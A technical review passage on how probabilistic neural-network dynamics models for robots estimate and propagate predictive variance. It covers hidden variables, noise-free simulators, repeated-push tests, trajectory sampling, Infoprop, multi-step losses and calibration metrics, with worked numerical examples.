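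An ensemble does not fix this. Each resampled dataset contains jumps in both directions, as Kégl and colleagues point out, so every member learns the same wide Gaussian.

### A payload missing from the input

Hidden variables can produce a variance that looks exactly like motor noise. For example, a cart on a level, frictionless track might weigh 1 kg in half of the runs and 2 kg in the other half, when it carries a load. The network's input contains the cart's speed and the pushing force, but not the weight. The time step is 0.1 s, and nothing in any run is random.

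A force of 4 N changes the speed of the light cart by $4\times0.1/1=0.4$ m/s and that of the heavy cart by 0.2 m/s. The network has the same input in both cases, so its best mean is 0.3 m/s and its best standard deviation is 0.1 m/s. Other forces give:

| Force | 1 kg cart | 2 kg cart | Predicted mean | Predicted std. dev. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 N | 0.2 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
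| 4 N | 0.4 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 8 N | 0.8 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0.20 m/s |

The standard deviation is always a third of the mean. A second cart could always weigh 1.33 kg but have a bad motor, whose force varies randomly with a standard deviation of a third of the commanded value. For every commanded force, this cart would have the same mean and standard deviation as the first. Networks trained on the two carts would output the same Gaussians.

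The two carts need quite different control. One push of known force is enough to find the first cart's weight, after which its motion is perfectly predictable, but the second cart stays unpredictable however long one watches it. While the first cart's weight is unknown, its errors in a run all have the same sign, whereas the second cart's errors partly cancel. The gap between their errors therefore grows with time, and after ten steps the first cart's error is much larger.

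The predicted variance also depends on the mix of runs in the dataset. If 90% of the runs use the light cart, the mean for a 4 N push is 0.38 m/s and the standard deviation is 0.06 m/s. If all the runs use the light cart, the standard deviation is zero. A lab that happened to record mostly unloaded runs would conclude that the cart has little noise.

### Variance in simulators without noise

In a simulator we can check whether there is any randomness to learn. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2023), in *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, did this for four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that many of the papers in this field use. They took states from an agent's training runs, tried 30 random actions in each, and repeated every combination 100 times, for about 6 million transitions per robot. Relative to the spread of the states themselves,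 the spread of the outcomes was between $10^{-16}$ and $10^{-15}$. This is about the size of the rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. (Their formula averages squared deviations, so the numbers may be variances. The standard deviations would then be around $10^{-8}$, which is still negligible.)

A network whose variance matched the randomness of these simulators would output a variance of practically zero. Chua and colleagues plotted the one-step predictions of PETS for the angular velocity of a simulated pole on a cart after 100 trials, with an interval of two standard deviations around each prediction. Uncertainty was low where most of the data lay and higher at extreme velocities, where there were few data. They note that this holds for both kinds of uncertainty, including the one they call aleatoric. How often the robot had visited a velocity affects how well the model fits there,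 but it would not affect randomness in the cart and pole.

Abbas and colleagues tested the effect of misfit directly. They drew 5,000 points from the curve

$$y = x+\sin(4x)+\sin(13x)$$

for $x$ between -1 and 2, without any noise, and trained networks of three sizes with the Gaussian likelihood. The largest had three hidden layers of 64 units, the middle one a single layer of 2,048 units, and the smallest a single layer of 64. A separate network predicted the variance, and it had 64 hidden units in all three cases, so only the capacity of the mean changed.

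The large network fitted the curve. The other two could not fit it everywhere, and within the range of the training data their predicted variance was high where their errors were large. For example, a network that learned $x+\sin(4x)$ but missed the fastest wave, $\sin(13x)$, would have a root-mean-square error of 0.71. The best constant standard deviation would then be 0.71, even though the data contain no noise.

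Their explanation is that a complicated function can be described equally well as a simple function with complicated disturbances. For example, $x+\sin(x)$ is the straight line $x$ plus a disturbance, $\sin(x)$, that depends on $x$.

Abbas and colleagues also tried four methods meant for epistemic uncertainty, including ensembles of ten networks. When the networks were too small, all of these methods failed to show the errors inside the training range. The data were plentiful there, so the networks had settled on similar wrong curves. (The paper presents these results as plots from one run and reports that other runs and learning rates agree.)

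They then used this property for control, again on Acrobot, whose transitions are deterministic. Their learning algorithm estimates the value of a state partly from simulated trajectories of up to four steps. When the dynamics model had only 4 or 16 hidden units, these trajectories could ruin learning. Abbas and colleagues therefore gave each trajectory length a weight that falls exponentially with the sum of the predicted variances over its steps. Even the model with 4 hidden units then no longer harmed learning, and the agent needed less data than the same algorithm without a model. Weighting by ensemble disagreement worked about as well early on, but performance collapsed later in training, presumably because the ensemble members had converged to similar wrong predictions.

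They also measured how well each signal tracked the model's squared error, using an ensemble of 20 such tiny networks. The correlation rose during training for the predicted variance and fell for the disagreement, and the sum of the two signals was the best indicator throughout. This is good evidence that a predicted variance can show where a model is wrong. It also makes the predicted variance a bad measure of randomness, since Acrobot is deterministic. The weighting would also make an agent distrust a model that describes a noisy state perfectly.

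Seitzer and colleagues found the same kind of variance on contacts that their networks had effectively ignored, but in their case the cause was the training procedure rather than network size.

### Tests with noise of a known size

A stronger test adds noise of a known size and compares it with the predicted variance. Chua and colleagues did the first half of this with their sine curve. They added Gaussian noise with variance

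$$0.0225\,\Big|\sin\!\big(\tfrac32x+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\big)\Big|,$$

so the standard deviation rises to 0.15 and falls to zero at three places in the data. The paper shows the fitted model as a plot, with no figure for how closely the predicted variance follows the true one. A one-dimensional curve is also about the easiest case there is, and Singh's similar test showed that a network can get the average noise right there and miss most of the variation.

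Their second experiment added Gaussian noise to the actions of a simulated robot, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the permitted range. Ensembles of probabilistic networks earned more reward, and more consistently, than models without a variance output. On the cart and pole, with noise at 10% of the range, methods also had to carry the uncertainty through the simulated trajectories to perform consistently.

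This is a realistic test of whether a variance output helps a controller cope with noise, but not of whether the variance is right. Reward depends on which action sequence the planner ranks first, and a variance that is twice too large everywhere may leave that ranking unchanged. A direct comparison would have been easy in a simulator, by resetting to one state, sending the same command 100 times with new noise, and comparing the scatter of the outcomes with the network's variance. The covariance of the outcomes should be close to $BSB^\top$, with $S$ known exactly.

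Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, added noise to the sensors instead. Their simulated pendulum and cart with a pole remain deterministic, and only the agent's readings are noisy. In one version, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.025 or 0.05 in every state. In the other, the standard deviation grows with the size of the state, from zero up to 0.05. The readings then have no noise when the cart stands still in the middle of the track, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.014 when it stands still 1.2 m from the middle.

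On the pendulum with constant noise, about 68% of the outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation throughout training, as expected for a calibrated Gaussian. The predicted variance came from an ensemble and included the disagreement between its members. This is the clearest agreement between predicted variance and noise of known origin among these experiments, but it only tests predictions of the next noisy reading. With widely spread states and a slope near 1, the formula for sensor noise gives a standard deviation of about 0.071 for an added noise of 0.05, because the input reading is noisy too. A model can reach 68% coverage only if it predicts a standard deviation near this larger value.

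A well-calibrated model in this test therefore overstates the sensor noise by about 40% and predicts a spread for a pendulum that has none. Sharma and Precup describe the predicted covariance as irreducible randomness in the environment, which is true only if the sensor counts as part of the environment. For the version where the noise grows with the state, they report reward but not coverage, although coverage would show whether the network had learned where the noise is high.

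### Repeating the same action

On a real robot, nobody knows the size of the noise in advance. The most direct way to measure it is to repeat one action many times from the same state and compute the spread of the outcomes. This spread cannot come from the model, because the measurement does not use one.

Researchers have studied this most for *planar pushing*, in which a robot pushes an object that lies flat on a table. The object's motion depends on its friction with the table, which is hard to predict. Yu and colleagues published a dataset of such pushes in 2016. According to *Let's Push Things Forward* (2019), a survey of robot pushing, the dataset contains more than a million samples of the positions of pusher and object and of the forces between them, and Yu and colleagues used it to describe how much friction varies and to check common simplifying assumptions. The recordings cover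 different shapes, materials, pushing directions, contact points, speeds and accelerations, and any of these that a model leaves out becomes a hidden variable.

Bauzá and Rodriguez built on this evidence of variability in *A probabilistic data-driven model for planar pushing* (2017). Their model predicts the most likely outcome of a push and how much the outcome will vary. It is a Gaussian process like PILCO's, except that its noise level depends on the push.

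*Terminal Matters* applies the repeated-action test to a neural network trained with the Gaussian likelihood. The network takes as input a push, described by the side of the object, the contact point along that side and the distance, and predicts a mean and a variance for the object's change in position and orientation. For each object, the robot made up to 1,000 random pushes as training data. It then made 100 other pushes ten times each, and the paper treats the mean and covariance of the ten outcomes as the true values. The tests used a mustard bottle and a can in simulation, and a cracker box and the toy truck on a real robot. The test set took as many pushes as the training set, which may be one reason such tests are rare.

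On the two real objects, the error of the predicted standard deviation fell with more training pushes. The predicted mean was at first less accurate than that of a network trained on squared error, but it caught up with more data. The paper attributes the lower initial accuracy to poor variance estimates, which distort how much weight the likelihood gives each error, the problem that Seitzer and colleagues described.

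This is the best available evidence that a likelihood-trained network can come to match real scatter on a physical system, but the paper measures the mismatch as a root-mean-square error, which doesn't show whether the predicted variance is too high or too low. The variance could be too high because it includes misfit or too low because the network overfits, and the error would be the same if the differences were equally large.

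Ten repeats also give only a rough value for the truth. For Gaussian outcomes, the relative error of a standard deviation from $K$ repeats is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}},$$

which is 24% for 10 repeats and 10% for about 50. Even a perfect network would therefore appear to be wrong by roughly a quarter on a typical push. Pooling all 100 pushes reduces the error in the overall level to about 2%, so ten repeats are enough to find out whether the predicted variances are too large on average.

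Repeats can also separate the two parts of the variance. Suppose a network predicts that a push moves a box by 5.4 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Ten repeats move it by 5.0 cm on average, with a scatter of 0.3 cm. The squared scatter (0.09 cm²) and the squared error of the mean (0.16 cm²) add up to 0.25 cm², the network's variance. The network has correctly predicted the size of its own errors, but its standard deviation is 1.7 times that of the push, and 64% of its variance comes from the error in its mean. More data or a better network could remove that part.

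The measured scatter depends on what the experimenter keeps the same. If someone pushes the cart of unknown weight ten times with 4 N and never changes the load, the speed changes by the same amount every time and the scatter is zero. If they draw a new load before each push, the scatter is 0.1 m/s. For a planner that works within one run, zero is the right comparison because the load does not change during the run, but a network trained on all runs predicts a scatter of 0.1 m/s.

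Repeated trials also never start from exactly the same state. Suppose a robot puts a box back with an error of 1 mm, and a 1 mm shift in the contact point near the box's corner changes the rotation by 5 degrees. The repeats will then scatter by about 5 degrees even if the push is perfectly repeatable. Errors like this make the measured scatter too high. Running all the repeats on one patch of table in one afternoon makes it too low.

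The MuJoCo simulator gives identical outcomes for identical states, so any scatter among repeated pushes must come from added noise or from something outside the network's input, such as the arm's starting posture or the object's position on the table. The network in *Terminal Matters* does not take the object's position as input because the paper assumes that a push has the same effect everywhere.

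The test is nearly impossible for some robots. A box stays where a person puts it, but the Wheelbot enters a corner leaning and moving at nearly 1 m/s, so it can't be held in that state. Someone would have to drive it into the same state repeatedly, and the differences between attempts might exceed the noise.

### What data without repeats can show

Most dynamics datasets never repeat the same input exactly, so some noise-free function passes through all of the points. A smoother function with noise around it also explains the data. The data can't rule out either description without an assumption about which functions are plausible.

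One such assumption is that the dynamics change little between nearby inputs. Two outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the same input differ only by noise, so half of their average squared difference is the noise variance, whatever the function. For inputs a small distance $\delta$ apart, the function also contributes:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-y_2)^2\big]\approx\sigma^2+\tfrac12\,\big(f'(x)\,\delta\big)^2 .$$

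On the noise-free curve that Abbas and colleagues used, 5,000 points lie about 0.0006 apart on average. Comparing neighbours would give a noise level of roughly 0.006. A network that missed the fast wave would predict a noise level of 0.71, so the comparison would show that its variance is misfit.

The method breaks down with more inputs. The Wheelbot has ten state numbers and two torques. If its 13 million transitions were spread evenly over these twelve dimensions, there would be about four points along each, and neighbours would be very far apart. Real trajectories fill much less of the space, so neighbours are closer than that, but few would count as repeats. States the robot rarely visits, such as the start of a slide, may have no repeats.

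Another option is to train larger networks on more data and check whether the predicted variance on new transitions falls. The comparison of networks of three sizes is a small version of this experiment. Any variance that disappears was not noise. The variance that remains may be noise, but it may also come from a hidden variable missing from the inputs, which a larger network cannot recover, or from training that got stuck, as likelihood training did for ten million updates on Seitzer and colleagues' sine curve.

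The order of the errors in time provides information that a one-step loss ignores. Suppose we take ten pushes of 4 N from one run of the cart and subtract the predicted 0.3 m/s from each result. If the load is the hidden variable, the ten differences are all 0.1 or all -0.1, and so is their average. If the motor is noisy and its errors are independent, the average will typically be within about 0.03 of zero. This comparison requires a record of which transitions belong to the same run, but not exact repeats.

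Checking whether errors are correlated over time also requires an assumption, that true noise is independent from one step to the next. A gust of wind lasts for many steps, so it would produce errors like those from a hidden load. Model misfit also produces correlated errors, because a robot passes through similar states in consecutive steps and the network makes similar errors in them. Correlated errors therefore show that the predicted variance includes something other than independent noise at each step, but they don't identify the source.

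## Carrying the variance through many prediction steps

A planner needs to predict where the robot might be after 20 or 50 steps, but a probabilistic network predicts only one step and takes a single state as input. After the first step the planner has a distribution of states, which it must somehow pass through the network again.

### Why the result stops being Gaussian

The network's first output is a Gaussian over $s_1$. Each possible $s_1$ then leads to its own Gaussian over $s_2$, so the distribution of $s_2$ is an average of all these Gaussians, weighted by the probability of each $s_1$:

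$$p(s_2\mid s_0)=\int \mathcal N\big(s_2;\,\mu(s_1),\Sigma(s_1)\big)\;\mathcal N\big(s_1;\,\mu(s_0),\Sigma(s_0)\big)\,ds_1 .$$

If the mean is a linear function of the state and the Gaussian noise has constant variance, a Gaussian state distribution stays Gaussian after each prediction step. For one state variable with slope $F$ and noise variance $v$, the variance follows $V_{t+1}=F^2V_t+v$. This rule fails if the mean function is nonlinear or the noise depends on the state, and both are normally true of a neural network. Kandemir and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sampling-Free Probabilistic Deep State-Space Models* that only linear transitions have an exact solution.

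Suppose a car has just left a turn, and its heading is uncertain by 0.5 radians (one standard deviation, about 29 degrees) either side of straight ahead. It then drives 10 m. Its possible end points lie on an arc of a circle with a radius of 10 m, and no Gaussian has that shape. The usual approximations give:

| Method | Average distance ahead | Std. dev. ahead | Std. dev. sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
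| Mean only | 10 m | 0 | 0 |
| Linearisation | 10 m | 0 | 5.0 m |
| Moment matching | 8.8 m | 1.6 m | 4.4 m |
| Many sampled particles | 8.8 m | 1.6 m | 4.4 m |

The mean-only method feeds each predicted mean back in as the next input and ignores the variance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned models for robots, warns that this is not valid in general for nonlinear dynamics. Here the method overestimates the average distance by 1.2 m.

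Linearisation replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around the predicted mean, which makes the linear rule usable again. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Lateral Motion Prediction Model with Improved Response Fidelity*, do this for a road vehicle. They update the covariance $P_t$ with

$$P_{t+1}=A_tP_tA_t^\top+G_tQ_tG_t^\top ,$$

where $Q_t$ is the covariance of the network's predicted noise, and $A_t$ and $G_t$ are the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state and the noise. Their "state" has 44 numbers because it includes the last ten measurements, so a disturbance can affect later predictions through the history as well.

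*Moment matching* replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. PILCO did this with its Gaussian process. Look and colleagues do it inside a neural network, one layer at a time, which takes about as much computation as sampling 12 trajectories. In the car example, this Gaussian has the correct mean and variance, but it puts 23% of its probability more than 10 m ahead, where the car cannot be.

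Sampling preserves the arc shape of the distribution of predicted states. The planner simulates many copies of the state, called *particles*, and draws a random next state for each. It needs enough particles, because a standard deviation estimated from only 20 is typically off by about 16%.

Chua and colleagues compared several of these methods on simulated robots. The type of network affected the reward much more than the propagation method did. Moment matching did well on low-dimensional tasks but was unreliable on the simulated running robot.

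### Trajectory sampling

With an ensemble, the planner must also decide which network moves each particle. The method in PETS is called *trajectory sampling*:

1. Make 20 copies of the current state.
2. Assign one of the five networks to each particle at random.
3. Draw each particle's next state from its network's Gaussian, using the particle's own state and the planned action.
4. Repeat step 3 up to the planning horizon, then average the reward over the particles.

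Chua and colleagues define two versions. In *TS1*, each particle gets a new randomly chosen network at every step, while in *TS∞* it keeps the same network for the whole trajectory.

The choice between TS1 and TS∞ matters a lot over many steps. Take the five networks from the ensemble example, with means of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 and variances of 0.04. Suppose these are predicted changes in one state variable and are the same at every step. After ten steps, the predicted noise contributes a variance of $10\times0.04=0.4$ under both methods. In TS1, the differences between the networks mostly average out and add only $10\times0.004=0.04$, which is 9% of the total. In TS∞, a particle that follows the second network gains an extra 0.1 at every step and ends up 1.0 above the ensemble average. The disagreement between networks therefore adds $100\times0.004=0.4$, half of the total.

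TS∞ is better justified because each network is one guess at the dynamics, and the real dynamics do not change between steps. *SJEPA* (2026), which fits a mixture of formulas and learned corrections to dynamics, recommends drawing one model per rollout because redrawing it would add variation over time that the system does not have. With TS∞, the two kinds of uncertainty can also be separated after many steps, since particles that share a network differ because of predicted noise, while the averages of these groups differ because the networks disagree.

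Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, also keep the same network throughout each rollout. There is little evidence that this helps in practice. Look and colleagues compared redrawing a network's random weights at every step with keeping them fixed, using eight ordinary regression datasets. On five, the difference was within one standard error, and on the other three, the version with fixed weights did not finish training within 72 hours. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe TS1 as the standard method.

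### Ten pushes with an unknown load

Both versions of trajectory sampling draw the predicted noise anew at every step, so they treat it as independent over time. The cart from the previous section shows what happens when it isn't. Each 4 N push speeds up the light cart by 0.4 m/s and the heavy one by 0.2 m/s, and without the weight as an input the network predicts 0.3 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. (Assume that the recorded runs start at many different speeds, so the speed tells the network nothing about the load.)

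After ten pushes from rest, the light cart moves at 4 m/s and the heavy one at 2 m/s, so the average is 3 m/s and the true standard deviation is 1.0 m/s. A rollout that adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s at each step has a standard deviation of $0.1\times\sqrt{10}=0.32$ m/s after ten steps.

| Pushes | True std. dev. | Std. dev. with independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
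| 10 | 1.0 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| 100 | 10 m/s | 1.0 m/s |

A predicted variance can be correct at every step and still be badly wrong over a trajectory if the errors are correlated in time. Here the one-step variance is exactly right, but after ten steps the only two possible outcomes are both more than three predicted standard deviations from the mean, so a planner would treat them as nearly impossible.

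The correlated part does not have to be large. Suppose a hidden variable that stays constant causes a share $\rho$ of the one-step variance $v$, and independent noise causes the rest. If these errors simply add up, the variance after $T$ steps is

$$vT\,\big[1+(T-1)\rho\big].$$

With $\rho=0.1$, the true standard deviation after 100 steps is 3.3 times what independent noise would give. A one-step test cannot detect this, because the one-step variance is $v$ for any value of $\rho$.

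Sensor noise causes the opposite error. For the robot standing still, the network learns a variance of about $2r$, where $r$ is the variance of one sensor reading. The difference between two readings 100 steps apart also has a variance of $2r$, because the robot has not moved. A rollout that adds $2r$ at each step reaches $200r$ after 100 steps, so its standard deviation is ten times too large.

An ensemble does not solve the cart's problem, because all five networks learn the same Gaussian. TS1 and TS∞ both give 0.32 m/s.

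### Taking model error out of the rollout

In other cases, sampled trajectories scatter too much. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show this using a random walk with known noise. At each step, the state changes by the action plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, so after 100 steps the noise alone adds up to a standard deviation of 0.1. They trained an ensemble of five networks on 1,000 such walks and simulated 1,000 more with TS1. The simulated walks scattered much more widely than the real ones.

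The extra scatter comes from redrawing the network at each step. If the networks' means differ by a standard deviation of 0.02, each step has a variance of $0.0001+0.0004$, and after 100 steps the standard deviation is 0.22 instead of 0.1. Scattered particles also reach states with less data, where the networks differ more. (The networks in this experiment had two hidden neurons and trained for four passes through the data, so they probably disagreed more than usual.)

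A planner that accounts for how wrong a prediction could be should include the extra scatter. But when a learning algorithm trains a policy on simulated transitions, the scatter is a fault because it makes them less like real ones. Frauenknecht and colleagues designed *Infoprop* for this kind of training data.

Infoprop replaces the sampling step. For one state variable, it works like this:

1. It fuses the $E$ networks' predictions into one Gaussian. The fused variance is $\bar v=\big(\frac1E\sum_e 1/v_e\big)^{-1}$, and the fused mean $\bar\mu$ is an average that gives more weight to networks with smaller variances.
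2. It estimates the model error as the average squared distance of the networks' means from the fused mean, $v^\Delta=\frac1E\sum_e(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2$.
3. It draws a sample $\hat s$ from a randomly chosen network, as TS1 does.
4. It treats $\hat s$ as a noisy measurement of the real next state, with $v^\Delta$ as the variance of the measurement noise. It calculates $K=\bar v/(\bar v+v^\Delta)$ and draws the next state from a Gaussian with mean $\bar\mu+K(\hat s-\bar\mu)$ and variance $(1-K)\,\bar v$.

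The fusion formula comes from combining sensors. Fusing five independent sensors with a variance of 0.04 each gives a variance of 0.008. Networks trained on overlapping data are not independent, so Infoprop averages the inverse variances instead of adding them. Five networks with a variance of 0.04 each then have a fused variance of 0.04.

The last two steps look like a detour, because the result has exactly the fused distribution. Its variance is $K^2(\bar v+v^\Delta)+(1-K)\bar v=\bar v$, so drawing directly from the fused Gaussian would give the same scatter. The detour measures how much the model's sample reveals about the real next state. The two inputs from the ensemble section, one familiar and one not, differ greatly in this respect:

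| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Fused variance $\bar v$ | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Model error $v^\Delta$ | 0.004 | 1.13 |
| $K$ | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Remaining variance $(1-K)\bar v$ | 0.0036 | 0.039 |

Infoprop converts the remaining variance into an entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a state variable rounded to steps of size $\Delta z$, it is

$$H=\tfrac12\log_2\!\big(2\pi e\,(1-K)\,\bar v\big)-\log_2\Delta z .$$

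The unfamiliar input loses 1.7 bits more than the familiar one. Infoprop stops a rollout based on this loss, measured as entropy. The rollout ends if the entropy of a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of the recorded transitions, or if the sum of the entropies so far exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile (the loss of one of the model's best predictions). Infoprop checks each state variable separately, stops as soon as one exceeds either limit, and recalculates the limits whenever the ensemble is retrained.

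The remaining variance can never exceed the fused variance, however much the networks' predictions differ. If the unfamiliar input had a fused variance of 0.001 instead of 0.04, its remaining variance would be about 0.001, lower than for the familiar input. The rollout could then continue where the model's predictions are very unreliable. A predicted variance that is too small therefore makes the stopping rules less reliable, as well as making the simulated noise too small.

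### What Infoprop assumes

Frauenknecht and colleagues assume for both Infoprop and the safety filter UPSi that, wherever a rollout may continue, the predicted variance is at least as large as that of the true noise and the bias of the mean is negligible. Their evidence is the random walk, where Infoprop's trajectories scattered slightly more than the real ones and showed no clear bias.

The first assumption allows a variance that is too large, and Infoprop can't correct that. It removes the disagreement between the networks but keeps any fitting error that each network has learned as noise. For the ensemble section's five models of a deterministic robot, the fused variance is 0.027, so Infoprop would simulate noise for a robot that has none.

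Neither assumption addresses how errors at different steps are related. The cart with the unknown load satisfies both at every step, because the predicted variance equals the true one-step scatter and the mean is right on average. The networks agree, so the model error is close to zero and uncertainty about the load triggers neither stopping rule. But after ten pushes the rollout has a standard deviation of 0.32 m/s instead of the correct 1.0 m/s.

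### Infoprop in simulation

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested Infoprop on simulated robots in MuJoCo. They compared it with two other methods that train a policy on model rollouts: MBPO, which follows a fixed schedule of rollout lengths, and MACURA, which adapts the length to the model's uncertainty. After 120,000 steps of experience with a one-legged hopping robot, MBPO's rollouts lasted 11 steps and MACURA's at most 10, while Infoprop's lasted up to 100. In the state variable they plotted, Infoprop's data stayed close to the recorded data. When they allowed all three methods up to 100 steps, MBPO's rollouts spread out widely, and MACURA's were good at first but became inconsistent later.

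Infoprop learned about as well as MACURA or better and clearly outperformed MBPO. Its rollouts were longer than those of both methods on every robot except the four-legged ant, where rollout length fell during training. On a simulated humanoid, learning became unstable even though the simulated data still matched the recorded data. Frauenknecht and colleagues think the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward probably overfitted. In a separate test on the hopping robot, the strictest stopping rule gave the best data but an unstable policy, so more realistic rollouts don't always lead to better learning.

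These experiments are good evidence that removing disagreement makes long rollouts more realistic, but they only weakly test the assumption about variance. Tiwari and colleagues measured practically no noise in MuJoCo, so any positive variance a network predicts there is at least as large as the true variance. Testing whether a network understates the variance requires a system with known noise, like the random walk.

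### Training on several steps at once

Another approach is to train the model on its own long rollouts. Using the likelihood of a whole recorded trajectory usually doesn't change the objective, because when each prediction starts from the recorded state, that likelihood is a product of one-step likelihoods. Brunzema and colleagues show that the multi-step and one-step losses then have the same minimum if the network's features are fixed. On the cart data, the multi-step loss gives a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s however long the recorded runs are.

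A true *multi-step loss* starts from a recorded state, feeds the model's own predictions back in, and compares each of them with the recording. With squared error this is simple, and it often improves the mean:

- Lutter and colleagues found that horizons of three to five steps gave the best planning results on simulated robots. With longer horizons, the prediction error kept falling but the reward fell too.
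- Singh tested training on rollouts with the model of the four-legged ANYmal D. At 368 steps, the model trained on one-step targets had 5.9 times the error of the model trained on rollouts. At one step, the order was reversed.

Extending the likelihood in the same way is much harder, because the loss requires the probability density of the recorded state several steps ahead, and the integral for that density has no closed form. Lutter and colleagues therefore left multi-step likelihood training out of their comparison.

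A common shortcut is to sample a path through the model and apply the one-step likelihood to each step along it. Ye and colleagues train their vehicle model this way with four particles per sequence. Lengthening the training rollouts from 1 to 100 steps (one second) cut the error in the yaw rate from 4.4 to 0.86 degrees per second, compared with 2.7 for the plain physics equations. Part of the gain comes from an extra squared-error penalty on sideways velocity. Without it, the error in that velocity was three times as large.

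The shortcut can distort the variance. Consider a random walk with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a model that correctly predicts no average change and has one adjustable variance $v$. After $h$ steps, the recorded state has moved by $h$ random steps and the sampled path, which is one step behind, by $h-1$ of its own. The expected squared error is therefore $h\sigma^2+(h-1)v$. If we average the loss over steps 1 to $H$ and set its derivative to zero, we get

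$$v=\frac{H+1}{2}\,\sigma^2 .$$

With ten-step training, the shortcut's best variance is 5.5 times the true noise variance, whereas the exact multi-step likelihood would give $v=\sigma^2$. This is because the shortcut averages the logarithms of the particles' densities instead of taking the logarithm of their average. The random walk is an extreme case because nothing in it damps earlier errors. The effect would be smaller for a vehicle that settles after a disturbance.

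One published attempt appears to have predicted too little variance instead. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, trained a probabilistic network on two-step sampled paths from a simulated cart and pole. The learned variances weighted the two steps sensibly, with most of the weight on the first step when there was no sensor noise and a balance between the steps at 1% noise. But predictions further ahead were poor. Benechehab and colleagues suspect that the network underestimated the variance and that this made trajectories diverge, but they did not compare the variance with a known value, so the cause is uncertain. They suggest simulating many trajectories and measuring their spread at each horizon. The rest of the paper uses a weighted squared error without a variance.

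Brunzema and colleagues replace the likelihood with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\mathbb E\,|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,|X-X'| .$$

Here $y$ is the recorded value, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the prediction. The score penalises large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square, which keeps training stable when errors grow along a rollout. When the predicted standard deviation is 0.1 and the error is ten times that, the derivative of the likelihood loss with respect to the mean is 100 in magnitude, while the CRPS derivative is always below 1. Across 18 simulated systems and data from an unstable real robot, multi-step training with this score gave more accurate long rollouts and better-fitting distributions than one-step likelihood training. The rollout is computed without noise to avoid the integral.

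If the true distribution is Gaussian, the CRPS and the negative log-likelihood both reach their minimum at the true variance. For other distributions, their minima can differ. With the cart's two equally likely outcomes, the best standard deviation is 0.12 m/s under the CRPS and 0.10 m/s under the likelihood.

Even training on an exact multi-step likelihood could not fix the cart model. With independent noise at each step, matching the true variance of 1.0 after ten pushes would require a variance of 0.1 per step. That is a standard deviation of 0.32 m/s, which would make the prediction for a single push 3.2 times too wide. No single noise level matches the variance at both horizons, because the model cannot represent a load that stays the same throughout a rollout. A model that draws the load once at the start of each rollout and keeps it fixed would match both.

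## Calibration measured on learned control systems

The model of the cart with the unknown load predicts the correct variance for one push, but its standard deviation after ten pushes is a third of the true value. A calibration result therefore applies only to the prediction horizon tested. It also depends on the calibration measure, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### What each measure misses

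Take again the robot that balances calmly in half of its transitions and corners hard in the other half. Its prediction errors are Gaussian with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 0.1 when it balances and 0.4 when it corners. Four models make these same errors but predict different standard deviations:

| Model | Predicted std. dev., balancing / cornering | Within one std. dev. | Within two | Mean error over std. dev. | Loss |
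|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.1 / 0.4 | 68% | 95% | 0.80 | -2.22 |
| Five times too small | 0.02 / 0.08 | 16% | 31% | 4.0 | 18.56 |
| Same everywhere | 0.29 / 0.29 | 77% | 93% | 0.68 | -1.47 |
| Swapped | 0.4 / 0.1 | 60% | 69% | 0.80 | 4.81 |

*Coverage* is easy to interpret, but it is an average and can hide large errors. The model with the same standard deviation everywhere covers 99.6% of outcomes when the robot balances and 53% when it corners, but its overall coverage of 77% looks only slightly cautious. Cornering is when a controller most needs an accurate standard deviation. Coverage also counts a miss by three standard deviations the same as a miss by thirty. Checking coverage at a second level helps a little. The swapped model's coverage hardly rises between one and two standard deviations, which suggests that some of its intervals are far too wide and others far too narrow.

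A *calibration curve* plots, for each probability $p$, the fraction of outcomes that fell below the model's $p$-quantile, which is the value the model predicts the next state will fall below with probability $p$. A calibrated model gives a diagonal line. Kégl and colleagues reduce the curve to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal. For Gaussian errors, the KS is 0.16 whether the predicted standard deviation is half or twice the right size, so the statistic doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Each end of an interval can be off by the full gap, so a KS of 0.05 allows coverage to be wrong by up to 10 percentage points.

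The *mean error over the predicted standard deviation* should be 0.80, not 1, if the model is calibrated and its errors are Gaussian. For a standard Gaussian variable $Z$,

$$\mathbb{E}|Z| = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_0^\infty z\,e^{-z^2/2}\,dz=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx 0.80 .$$

A Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average size of $0.80\,\sigma$, so over many transitions, a calibrated model's average error size is also 0.80 times its average predicted standard deviation. A higher ratio means the model is overconfident overall. But the swapped model also has a ratio of 0.80, even though it predicts large errors where they are small.

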